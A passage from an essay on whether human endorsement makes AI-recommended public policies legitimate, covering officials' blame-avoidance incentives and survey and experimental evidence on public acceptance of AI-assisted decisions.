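Fear of blame can even make an endorser less independent. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, write that officials adopt algorithmic advice partly to justify difficult decisions, and that ethicists worry officials will rely on it too much because they fear punishment for departing from it. Suppose an official thinks there is a 60% chance that the AI is wrong about a measure. If she follows it and it is wrong, she can say that everyone trusted the same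 system, so count her blame as 1. If she overrules it and it was right, her blame is 3. Her expected blame is 0.6 for following the AI and 1.2 for overruling it, so if she wants to minimise blame, she follows advice she thinks is probably mistaken. She would overrule it only if she were more than 75% sure it was wrong. The public sees her taking responsibility for the recommendation and does not know that she doubts it.

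One way to check whether an endorser is really accountable is to ask what would have changed their mind. A union could answer that it would have opposed the formula if the fund had run out within two years under the revenue losses of 2008. Opponents can then test the calculation or argue that two years is too short. If the endorser can say only that the AI's analysis was thorough, opponents have no specific claim to test or dispute.

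### What people accept in surveys

Survey evidence suggests that people want a human in charge but don't object much to AI assisting that person. A German experiment from 2020, reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), found that people considered fully autonomous AI decisions illegitimate but were more accepting when AI supported human decision-makers. In a survey reported in The Living Library's *Democracy by algorithm?*, people in Britain and Japan were more willing to let AI assist their representatives than to delegate decisions to it, which the British especially opposed.

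The most relevant recent experiment is about where to build wind turbines. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, randomly assigned 1,205 Germans to read about one of two procedures. In one, an AI system proposed sites using data that included local acceptance of wind power, and in the other, a citizens' council proposed them. The regional authority had to approve the sites in both procedures. Half of the participants also read a quotation that presented energy as a matter of national security, which made no significant difference. The table gives the average ratings, from 1 to 5, of those who didn't read the quotation.

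| What people rated | AI proposed the sites | Citizens' council proposed the sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people like them could influence the process | 2.76 | 2.98 |
| Whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate | 3.09 | 3.08 |
| Whether it would achieve its goals | 3.42 | 3.40 |
| Whether they accepted the decision | 3.30 | 3.33 |

Only the gap in influence was statistically significant, and it was small. It may have come from the council, which gave citizens a visible part, rather than from dislike of AI. Lünich and colleagues contrast their results with a survey in which only about 15% of Germans favoured AI in political decisions, and suggest that people are more pragmatic about a concrete case than about the general idea. They did their fieldwork in summer 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so attitudes may have changed since.

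Officials approved the sites in both versions, so the experiment can't show what human approval added. Researchers don't yet seem to have isolated the effect of a human endorser on support for an AI-recommended policy. An experiment on labels comes close. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that messages about public policies moved the views of more than 1,500 Americans by almost 10 percentage points. Labelling the messages as written by an AI or a human expert made no difference, although most participants believed the labels. If endorsements work in the same way, a human name may add little to an argument that people already find convincing. But the labels described who wrote the messages, not whether a group the reader trusts endorsed them, and participants could judge the arguments as well as the source.

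Factual information about AI seems to shape people's views more than experience with it does. According to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026), Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv assigned more than 1,500 workers to a human or an algorithmic boss. The experience had little effect on the workers' views of AI in government, but factual information changed those views significantly. General reassurance has less effect, as in a 2023 Belgian experiment described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, where information about ethical AI hardly affected trust or support for policies, though greater human involvement and a chance to appeal might improve people's views.

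A better test would describe the same AI-designed measure to four groups. The first would be told only that an AI recommended it, and the second that their union had endorsed the AI's recommendation without checking it. The third would be told that the union had endorsed it after checking the formula against past recessions, and the fourth that the union's own analysts had designed it. If the second and third groups supported the measure equally, the union's name would be reassuring people without giving them a better reason to agree.

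Even a clear result wouldn't settle whether the policy was legitimate. Lafont argues that citizens' perceptions of legitimacy can't answer a question about what they ought to accept, any more than philosophers' perceptions can. People may accept an opaque policy because someone they trust signed it, and their acceptance would make it less likely that anyone asked the signer for reasons.
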